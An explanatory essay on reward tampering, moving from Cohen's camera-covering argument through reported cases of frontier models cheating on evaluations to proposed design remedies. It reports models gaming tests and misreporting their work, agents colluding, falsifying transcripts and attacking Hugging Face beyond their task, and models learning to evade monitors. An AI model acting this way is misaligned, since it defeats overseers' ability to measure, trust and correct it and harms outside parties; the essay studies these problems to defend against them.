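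The research organisation METR (2026) encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the model attempts more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids, and it normally counts a cheating run as a failure.

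METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the runs with detected cheating.

| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
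| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model can't do the task without cheating, which may be wrong, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

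In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. Like Cohen's agent, the model was gathering information about how its work would be judged. But reading the expected answer does not change how the scorer works, and none of the examples METR published involves changing a score.

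OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions because of their review.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system, within set rules, to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers called a flag. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of models as five. The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for the answer, or attacked systems that were not the target, including the ones they were running on.

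More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than others. AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large influence. Its figures are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cheating.

It was often hard to tell what the models had been thinking, because many did not discuss the cheating in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. But in some runs, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead. A chain of thought that doesn't discuss cheating therefore doesn't show that the model was unaware of how its score would be decided.

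*Why do models task game* offers better evidence that a system can take the scoring into account. In one of its test environments, the model had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing what the dashboard displayed. A local script checked both requirements, but the automatic check for accepting the work covered neither. The model was instructed to mark its work as ready only if it succeeded.

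In one run, DeepSeek v4 Pro read the project files, noticed the gap in the automatic check and twice decided not to exploit it. It found an honest version that took 224 milliseconds. It eventually submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds but whose output was only a 7.7 per cent match for the original, and it left the mismatch out of its description of the work. This behaviour occurred in 2 of 77 runs. The study found that the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and credit for partial success influenced whether it gamed tasks, and a crude habit wouldn't explain that influence. The study did not estimate how much task gaming in general comes from beliefs about oversight.

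DeepSeek v4 Pro learned from the files what the automatic check covered, so it did not need to run an experiment to find out. Cohen's agent could similarly learn about its camera from a wiring diagram.

Measured cheating rates for the same model vary widely between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1 per cent for the same model in tests by the security company Gray Swan. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a rate of about 30 per cent for the model on a third benchmark, which is still in development. The first two sources both report that some Grok and Gemini models cheat in half or more of the tests.

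CheatBench covers many kinds of shortcut, and a model that looks up an answer may have no tendency to alter the scorer. A model's cheating rate therefore can't be used to estimate how likely it is to tamper with its reward.

### The agents that tried to understand their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded after six days at OpenAI that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how their scorer worked, more than stealing answers. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

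The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag as proof. For an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, an agent can't get the flag through the specified vulnerability, so the task is impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

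Within hours, the agents had a general method for producing the correct flag, but they did not think the flag would be enough. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag.

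The agents spent days working out how to fool a reader that didn't exist. Some tried to substitute easier target programs, and others looked for ways to alter transcripts or interfere with the grading. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated.

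These agents already understood that a score might depend on what the scorer sees, since they were asking whether the scorer looked only at the flag or also at the transcript. An agent with a distal model would have thought its score depended on actually using the specified vulnerability, but the July agents looked for ways to make it appear that they had used it. This supports Cohen's assumption that a capable agent will think of the proximal model, and suggests that a system that has read about graders may start from that model without needing a test to reach it.

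The agents ran tests to learn the details of the scorer. Each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't see how the scorer had treated that answer. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended. This put their own submissions at risk and brought them no benefit. The first successful tests revealed little except that something had read the flag.

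One agent weighed a more ambitious test much as Cohen's agent would. It put the chance that the known method gave the right flag at more than 90 per cent. It estimated that the new test would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and that the risk of spoiling its submission was perhaps more than 20 per cent, so it dropped the plan.

Sharing the results can make a very risky test worthwhile for the group. In the earlier example, the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.01, and covering the camera would then earn an extra 0.4 a step. On average, the answer is worth 0.004 a step to every agent that learns it. Suppose the tester is certain to be shut down and so loses the 0.6 a step it would have earned from honest work. If $k$ other agents learn the answer, the group gains in the long run when

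$$0.004\,k > 0.6, \quad \text{that is, when } k > 150$$

With 700 other agents, the group gains 2.8 a step and loses only 0.6. An agent working alone would never accept certain shutdown for this information, but an agent that valued every other agent's reward as highly as its own would accept it. The calculation assumes that people shut down only the tester.

Some of the July agents described their tests as altruistic, and an agent interested only in its own reward would have no reason to run them. But agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and told some that they no longer had a valid score to protect because they had already seen the flag. These agents had less to lose, so it is hard to say how much of the cooperation was a real willingness to give up reward.

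The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers.

The investigators could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and almost all the others were copies of an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, so it is unclear what they would have submitted.

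It is also unclear how closely these agents resemble Cohen's, which covers the camera even though it can improve the world. Many were confident that their task was impossible, and they might have kept working if they could have succeeded.

### Why would a system tamper where people can see it?

Cohen expects that an agent will avoid anything that looks bad while people can still switch it off, but several of these systems did things that looked very bad. In one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried so persistently to get into the evaluation infrastructure that it set off a security alert. The July agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about faking transcripts. When they gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues saw no case where the stated reason was to trick people.

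This doesn't refute Cohen's claim, which concerns agents that plan for rewards far in the future. None of these systems is known to plan that way, or to have chosen between a distal and a proximal model after a long history that fitted both. Llama's grade was its reward from the start of the experiment, and the July agents had read how their scorer was supposed to work.

A short horizon could explain why a system would tamper so openly. Suppose cheating raises an agent's chance of passing a test from 10 to 60 per cent, and people catch it half the time, but only after it has its score. An agent that cares only about this test gains 0.5 of a pass by cheating and loses nothing if people catch it later. If it also cares about future tests, and would lose future passes worth $L$ if caught, cheating is worthwhile only when $0.5 > 0.5L$, or when $L$ is less than one pass. So the agent doesn't need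 a very long horizon to be deterred, if being caught has lasting consequences.

An AI system often has no reason to hide that it is tampering with its score. METR usually responds by recording a failure, which has no consequences for the system beyond that run. OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the July attack. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. An agent that planned over many runs and knew about OpenAI's response would have a good reason to hide what it was doing.

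METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

Training can produce concealment even in a system that doesn't plan ahead. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that penalties stopped the reward hacks a monitor detected, but the models still learned the ones it missed. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models are aware of monitoring and that evading it is the most efficient way for them to get their reward.

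Tentative evidence suggests that a newer model behaves better when it is told that its behaviour is being measured. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs when peralice placed it in a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to cheat. When the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

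These results came from a couple of days' work in a single environment, and concealment isn't the only explanation. Fable 5.2 may have taken the added line as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome and done what it thought people wanted. But peralice also found that the model had misreported numbers in its solutions. The model's account was so convincing that when the grader flagged cheating, the flags at first looked like grader errors.

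Low cheating rates are therefore hard to interpret. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's tests. A dishonest model that recognised the tests would score about as well as an honest one. Running the same test with and without a warning, as peralice did, could expose a model that behaves well only when warned, but not one that treats every run as a possible test.

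| Case | Did it alter the measurement? | Did it reason about where its score came from? | Did it test this? | Did it drop the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's agent | Yes, by covering the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B in Africa and Ting's experiment | It set its own grade, as the design allowed | No evidence | No evidence | Mostly, on summaries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's June tests | Not in the published examples | It reasoned about the evaluation | It looked for hidden tests | In the runs where it cheated |
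| DeepSeek v4 Pro in the dashboard run | No, it exploited a gap in the checks | Yes | It read the project files | Partly |
| The July agents that Wijk and colleagues studied | They tried, and falsified some records | Yes | Yes | Often, when the task was impossible |

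## Can the reward be defined so that covering the camera gains nothing?

Cohen's agent gains by covering its camera because its algorithm treats whatever number it receives as reward. Guarding the camera might stop a weak agent, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable. They and others have tried to change what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing from a false number.

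### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what several idealised agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. In their setup, every observation passes through a device called the delusion box before reaching the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box that can alter the observation in any way.

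An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. The reward is only part of what the agent observes, so it can leave the rest unchanged and still see the world clearly. Covering the camera with the sheet of paper also leaves the agent's view of the world intact if the camera only reads the display.

Ring and Orseau also work out how sure the agent must be that the box exists. Let $P$ be that probability and $\bar{r}$ the reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ a step, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, so the agent uses it at the latest when

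$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns 0.6 a step, the threshold is about 71 per cent. This is far above the 1 per cent at which an agent with a long future would test the sheet of paper, because it is a cautious bound. It assumes that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing, and that honest work earns a perfect reward in a world without a box. An agent that could try the box once and then go back to work would try it at a much lower probability.

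Removing the reward does not help much. The second agent has a goal written into its program, which it achieves when its observations match a certain pattern, and it prefers to achieve the goal soon. This agent will make the box output the shortest sequence of observations that fits the pattern. If achieving the goal without the box takes 20 steps and five faked observations would be enough, using the box is worthwhile once the agent assigns a probability above $2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000, to the box existing. A third agent, which values predicting its next observation correctly, makes the box output something easy to predict. Both agents stop observing the real world as a result.

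Only an agent that values knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world outside from faked observations. But that agent does not try to make the world better, so it would be poorly suited to the job in the displayed-number scenario.

The agents come to use the box and the sheet of paper for different reasons, though the two tricks look similar. Ring and Orseau define their first agent's utility as the reward in its observation, so the agent has no uncertainty about whether the reward stands for something else. Cohen's agent starts out uncertain about this and settles on the observed number after a test. A designer can therefore fix the first kind of agent by giving it a different utility function, but Cohen's agent has to learn what to value from the number.

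Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, because the box supplies a reward of 1 forever and the agent can lose reward only by losing its code. Cohen's agent builds a comet defence for much the same reason.

### Valuing the world model instead of the observations

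Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agents that delude themselves have utility functions defined on their observations, so he defined utility on the agent's model of the environment instead, which it learns from both its observations and its actions. Let $h$ be the history of observations and actions, and let $z$ be one possible history of the model's internal states, which describe the parts of the world that the agent can't see directly. The agent's utility is then

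$$u(h) = \sum_z \Pr(z \mid h)\, u_m(h, z)$$

where $u_m$ scores each possible hidden history, and the sum weights each score by how probable that hidden history is.

Suppose $u_m$ returns the number on the box, and according to the agent's model the box shows 0.6. The agent considers holding up a sheet with a 1 on it. Its model predicts that the camera will then see 1 and the box will still show 0.6, so the plan scores 0.6. Repairing another pump should raise the number on the box to 0.61, so the agent repairs the pump. Covering the camera would also deprive the agent of a good way to check its work.

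Such an agent might still hold up the sheet once. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard says that an agent that doesn't choose the delusion box may still experiment with it to learn how it works. After the experiment, the agent would know that the camera is easy to fool but would have no reason to fool it.

Hibbard reached the idea partly by introspection. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he writes that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. He grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

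That reply deals with mistaken beliefs about the world. It doesn't explain how $u_m$ comes to refer to the box rather than the picture of the box, and that problem remains even if the agent has a perfect model of both.

### Three places to interfere

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse tampering. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and the agent's decisions and rewards are marked. An agent can have an instrumental goal to change something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The camera's picture lies on such a path because the agent can change the picture and the picture determines the reward. A remedy must redefine the agent's objective to remove this path.

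The method can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. It applies to agents that maximise the stated objective, so it doesn't settle the dispute over what training produces.

In this analysis, the reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. In the displayed-number scenario, it is the text-recognition program. The agent could interfere with the program itself, the feedback designers use to train it, or the program's input. Everitt and colleagues classify the first two as reward function tampering and treat input tampering separately.

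| What the agent interferes with | Example from Everitt and colleagues | Counterpart in the displayed-number scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Using a bug in a Super Mario game to run arbitrary code and change the score | Rewriting the text-recognition program so that it always returns 1 |
| The feedback that trains it | Forging an update from the manufacturer | Mislabelling the pictures that designers use to improve the program |
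| Its inputs | A self-driving car using a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived | Holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera |

Covering the camera's view with a sheet of paper is input tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it. The agent has changed the relation between the picture and the number on the box, which is the feature that matters for the task.

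An agent that can see only through the camera its reward function uses has some reason to leave the lens clear. But the agent in the scenario probably has other ways to see, so it would lose very little by covering a camera that only reads the display.

### Judging plans by today's reward function

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Two weights, each either 1 or −1, determine the reward:

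$$R_t = w^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + w^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The agent can flip a weight by standing on a certain tile. The weights start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, but the user corrects them if the agent passes by. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both weights to 1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it gets a reward of 2, while the user's weights would give it 0.

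An ordinary agent adds up the rewards that it will receive under whatever weights are then in force. In current-reward-function optimisation, an agent planning at time $k$ uses the weights of time $k$ to score every future state $S_t$:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; w_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; w_k)$$

If an agent scores plans with its current weights, changing those weights later can't raise a plan's score. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the same principle, in which the agent evaluates plans with its current utility function instead of predicting what that function will later output. Byrnes's planner rejects tampering for a similar reason, because it judges new plans by its existing desires.

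The change of objective leaves open how the agent should treat its own future behaviour. An agent whose current weights reward collecting rocks may foresee that corrected weights would make it collect diamonds. If it takes this into account, it has a reason to protect its current weights, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would always use its current weights, it has no reason to avoid the user, who then corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. For a first attempt at a reward function, letting people change it seems much more important.

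Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a related grid where the agent can push around the words that state the rules. The rules initially reward diamonds, but the grid has more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. Another agent kept separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, and followed the estimate for whichever one the current rules named. It left the word alone, and it earned less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

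The guarantee assumes that the score depends on the state of the world and not on future weights, and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption would fail, for example, if other agents could read the weights, because an agent might then change its weights to convince the others that it would cooperate.

In the displayed-number scenario, an agent of this type would plan by imagining future pictures and running today's text-recognition program on them. It would gain nothing by rewriting the program or writing a 1 into the memory cell, because today's program would still read 0.6 from a picture of the box. This is progress, since no amount of reward data could rule out the hypothesis that the memory cell was what counted. Here the designers rule it out by giving the agent the program and having it compute the reward itself.

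But if the agent imagines a picture of a sheet with a 1 on it, today's program still returns 1, so the agent has just as much reason to cover the camera as before.

### Judging beliefs instead of pictures

Everitt and colleagues therefore propose separate remedies for input tampering. One is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that an agent can be denied reward for walking up to the camera with a sheet of paper. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only for acting that way. They admit that anyone who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly.

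Their other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal. The reward function takes the agent's belief about the state of the world as input, and observations matter only because they keep that belief accurate. They illustrate this with another version of the grid, where the agent sees only four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view. A standard agent fills all four tiles with fakes and walks to the goal area. But adding one fake too many clears its view. To predict what it would see afterwards, the agent has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, so a reward function could use that part of its belief.

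The same reasoning applies to the sheet of paper. The agent could always take the sheet down, so a good model has to keep track of the number behind it. A display that the agent could never check again would be a harder case, because representing its number would not help a system trained only to predict its observations.

The reward function must also read the belief correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90 per cent sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the model from the first format to the second, a reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent could also look for beliefs that the function misreads. To remove the incentive to tamper with the model, Everitt and colleagues again have the agent plan as though it would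 keep its current model.

They conclude that designers can combine these principles so that, under reasonable assumptions, neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal, however capable the agent becomes. The conclusion requires a reward function that can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done.

### Asking about a different action

A related problem is that an action can affect the rating it receives. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, get around this with an algorithm that draws two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent takes one, and a supervisor rates the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its rating.

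The rating is an approval score, meaning the supervisor judges the action with its long-term consequences in mind. The agent can therefore ignore later ratings and maximise only the next one.

Let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's approval of the query $k$, and let $e(a)$ be the amount by which the action taken, $a$, falsely raises the rating. The average update is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + e(a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[e(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\big]$$

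The two expectations at the end separate because the algorithm draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second is zero because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1. So tampering does not change the average update.

Suppose the supervisor rates honest work 0.6 and covering the camera 0.2, and covering the camera adds 1 to any rating the agent receives. The agent does each half the time. In ordinary training, covering the camera gets 1.2 and honest work gets 0.6, so the agent learns to cover the camera. With separate queries, half of each action's ratings get the extra 1. Covering the camera then averages 0.7 and honest work averages 1.1, which preserves the true difference of 0.4.

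Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
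|---|---|---|
| From ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| From ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| From approval of the action taken, by Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| From approval of a separate query, by Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| From approval of the action taken, by policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| From approval of a separate query, by policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
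| From true rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning trains an estimate of how good each action is. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent presumably comes from bumping into them. The best agent with separate queries did no worse than that agent.

Switching from ordinary rewards to short-sighted approval produced much of the improvement, reducing tampering from 78 per cent to 18 or 26 per cent. Those agents still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for blocks. Separate queries then removed half to two-thirds of the remaining tampering.

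The penalty for tampering failed. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off.

These results average only two training runs per agent. The approval also came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, and most agents trained for about 100 million steps. A person could not rate nearly that many actions, and would often misjudge the long-term effects of those they did rate. In the displayed-number scenario, the box would have to rate proposed actions instead of reporting the state of the world.

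### When the false rating depends on the question

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, and Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. A sheet of paper instead replaces the rating with the number written on it. Suppose the sheet shows 1 and stays up for only one step. With the numbers above, covering the camera averages 0.6 and honest work averages 0.8. Training still favours honest work, but the difference has halved. If the agent covered the camera 99 per cent of the time, the difference would be 0.004, and if the sheet stayed up permanently, the agent would learn nothing more.

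Worse, an action might raise only the ratings of queries about that same action. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. An agent might, for instance, persuade its supervisor that covering cameras is a good idea. Suppose that doing this makes the supervisor rate covering at 1 for one step and leaves the rating of honest work at 0.6. If the agent does it with probability $p$, a query about covering earns on average

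$$0.2\,(1-p) + 1 \times p = 0.2 + 0.8\,p$$

This exceeds 0.6 only when $p$ is above one half. Training makes the habit stronger in that case and rarer when $p$ is below one half. The example fits the paper's suggestion that its method might still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step. This would be much less reassuring if the agent had already learned persuasion elsewhere.

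The method controls which actions training reinforces, but it doesn't stop the agent from pursuing high ratings. If training produced a planner that predicted the stored rating and chose both its action and its query to raise it, the planner would cover the camera and ask about something popular. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent trained under well-designed checks could still have reasons to tamper, because that depends on how its learning generalises. Cohen's worry is about planners, so this gap matters more for his argument than the 6 per cent does.

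### Learning which number counts

The remedies based on the agent's model need a way to connect the utility function to the box. Hibbard suggests that designers write specifications that will match the relevant objects once the agent has learned its model. He notes that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A specification may also match too much. For example, "a surface showing a number between 0 and 1" describes both the box and the sheet of paper. *The Pointers Problem* treats the general difficulty of pointing a goal at the right thing as "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment".

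Designers could instead let the agent learn the connection from experience, by fitting a utility function to its past beliefs about the world and the numbers it received. But the number on the box always matched the number in the camera's picture, so a function of either one fits the data equally well. The ambiguity in the 2022 argument therefore remains, but it now concerns the function meant to replace reward rather than the agent's hypotheses about reward.

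Suppose the agent is unsure and averages the two, with a weight $w$ on the number the camera sees:

$$u = (1-w)\,b + w\,c$$

If $w$ is 0.01 and the box shows 0.6, honest work scores 0.6, while honest work with a sheet of paper over the camera scores 0.604. The agent doesn't need to run an experiment to prefer the sheet. If putting up the sheet takes no effort, the agent prefers it for any $w$ above zero.

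This agent would still be far better than Cohen's, because 99 per cent of its utility depends on the box and it would go on repairing pumps. It stays that way only if it stops updating its utility function. If it keeps fitting the function to the numbers that arrive, every reading of 1 from a covered camera is evidence against the box, and $w$ rises towards 1. Freezing the function before the agent can interfere would prevent this, but the designers could then no longer correct the function by sending better numbers.

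Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that treat incoming data as evidence of what the user intends, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers people's goals from their behaviour. Such an agent has no reason to forge its evidence. But it needs a rule for how probable each piece of evidence is under each possible intention, and it can't learn this rule from data because it never observes the intention, so the designers have to supply it. For the displayed number, they would have to specify that a reading taken through a sheet of paper is not evidence about the box, and do the same for projectors, mirrors and whatever else a more capable agent might think of. They would still have this task if they used a button to mark false readings.

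They also consider having the agent maximise the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent then can't benefit from manipulating people's corrections. It could learn to predict those corrections without being told how to interpret each one, although it might ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. This protects the text-recognition program from bad updates, but it doesn't establish that the program should apply to the box rather than to the picture of it.

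Marcus Hutter co-wrote both this analysis and the 2022 article, and the two are compatible. The analysis assumes that designers can write a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly, and explicitly leaves open how to specify a good one. The article concerns an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. A utility function that reliably picked out the box would be a small step towards an agent that acts on a written goal. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing proposal for such an agent.

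Designers who could inspect the agent's world model might be able to do that step without sending any rewards. They could cover the camera themselves and see which variables changed. A variable that stood for the picture would change to the number on the sheet, while one that stood for the box would stay at 0.6, as long as the agent knew about the sheet. A variable tied to a second camera would also stay at 0.6, so the designers would have to cover each sensor in turn, and then all of them at once.

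## Which agent designs would break the argument?

Cohen told Hear This Idea that he thinks the most promising way to find new ideas in AI safety is to design idealised agents that break at least one of his assumptions. Redefining the reward changes what the agent pursues but leaves it free to plan far ahead. Other designs limit how far ahead the agent plans, make it plan for the worst case, or have it imitate people instead of pursuing reward.

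### Counting only the next few rewards

A short horizon breaks the fourth assumption, that the agent loses little by testing, but the agent might still cover the camera. Suppose it counts only the next reward. Honest work earns 0.6, and holding up a sheet with a 1 on it earns 1 if the proximal model is true and 0 otherwise. The agent will hold up the sheet once it gives the proximal model a probability above 0.6. But it has no reason to guard the sheet for years, so it has no reason to take the energy that people need.

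Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world while it optimises only the next hour of reward, though he is nervous about much longer horizons. The drawback of a one-hour horizon is that the agent ignores any later benefit. It would cancel a vaccination programme that lowered the number on the box this afternoon, even if the programme would raise the number for the next ten years.

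The program also needs some way to end the horizon. If it uses a timer, an agent that can stop the timer can make its hour last indefinitely. Cohen says designers should therefore ask how long the agent would take to break the timer, rather than how long it would take to conquer the world.

Suppose one reward arrives each second and the agent would need 50 minutes of its hour to disable the timer, giving up 1,800 in reward. If success would then bring another year of honest reward, about 19 million in total, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 1 in 10,500. This doesn't apply to an agent whose program plans a fixed number of steps ahead, because it needs no timer.

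### Sealing the operator in

Cohen has a more elaborate short-horizon design that seals the person who gives the rewards in a room with the computer. The usual thought experiment about boxing an AI puts only the AI in the box and lets it talk to someone outside, and Cohen accepts that a sufficiently advanced agent could use that conversation to gain power.

In his version, the agent can only display text to the operator, who asks questions and rewards satisfying answers. The episode ends before the operator leaves, and the agent counts only the rewards it receives during the episode, so it gains nothing from a plan that takes effect later. Equipment monitors for any sign that information might leak out and ends the episode early if it detects one. If the engineering works, the fifth assumption fails, because the agent cannot gain control of the outside world before the episode ends.

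The agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because how much of its past it learns from is a separate design choice from how much of its future it cares about.

It does mean that the agent can help only through what the operator comes to understand. The agent can't run a vaccination programme, but it could explain to the operator how to run one. It might also manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers. Cohen thinks this would be bad but not a disaster, since the damage would be limited to the operator's brain and the designers could keep adjusting the system until it gave useful answers.

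That seems a little optimistic, because an operator who leaves convinced of a false medical theory could hurt many people, even though the agent gains nothing from the harm. The door also sets the agent's horizon, rather as the clock does. If the agent earns reward every minute, it would prefer the operator to stay, and persuading the operator to stay for a month would give it a month's horizon. Designers could weaken this incentive by fixing the number of rewards in each episode.

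### Letting a supervisor look ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of a short horizon without making the agent useless at long tasks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA uses only the immediate reward $r^I$ and a supervisor's approval score $r^A$, which takes later effects into account like the ratings in the apple-collecting experiment:

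$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The agent can therefore learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, as long as the supervisor can see in advance why those actions are a good idea.

In one experiment, an agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes towards a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but the agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in. It can therefore earn more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then putting both boxes in the hole.

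Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalties never exceed 0.5 in total. After penalties, an agent earns at least 1.5 for two boxes and less than 1 for one. An agent that plans over the whole episode should therefore block the camera whenever it can do so in time.

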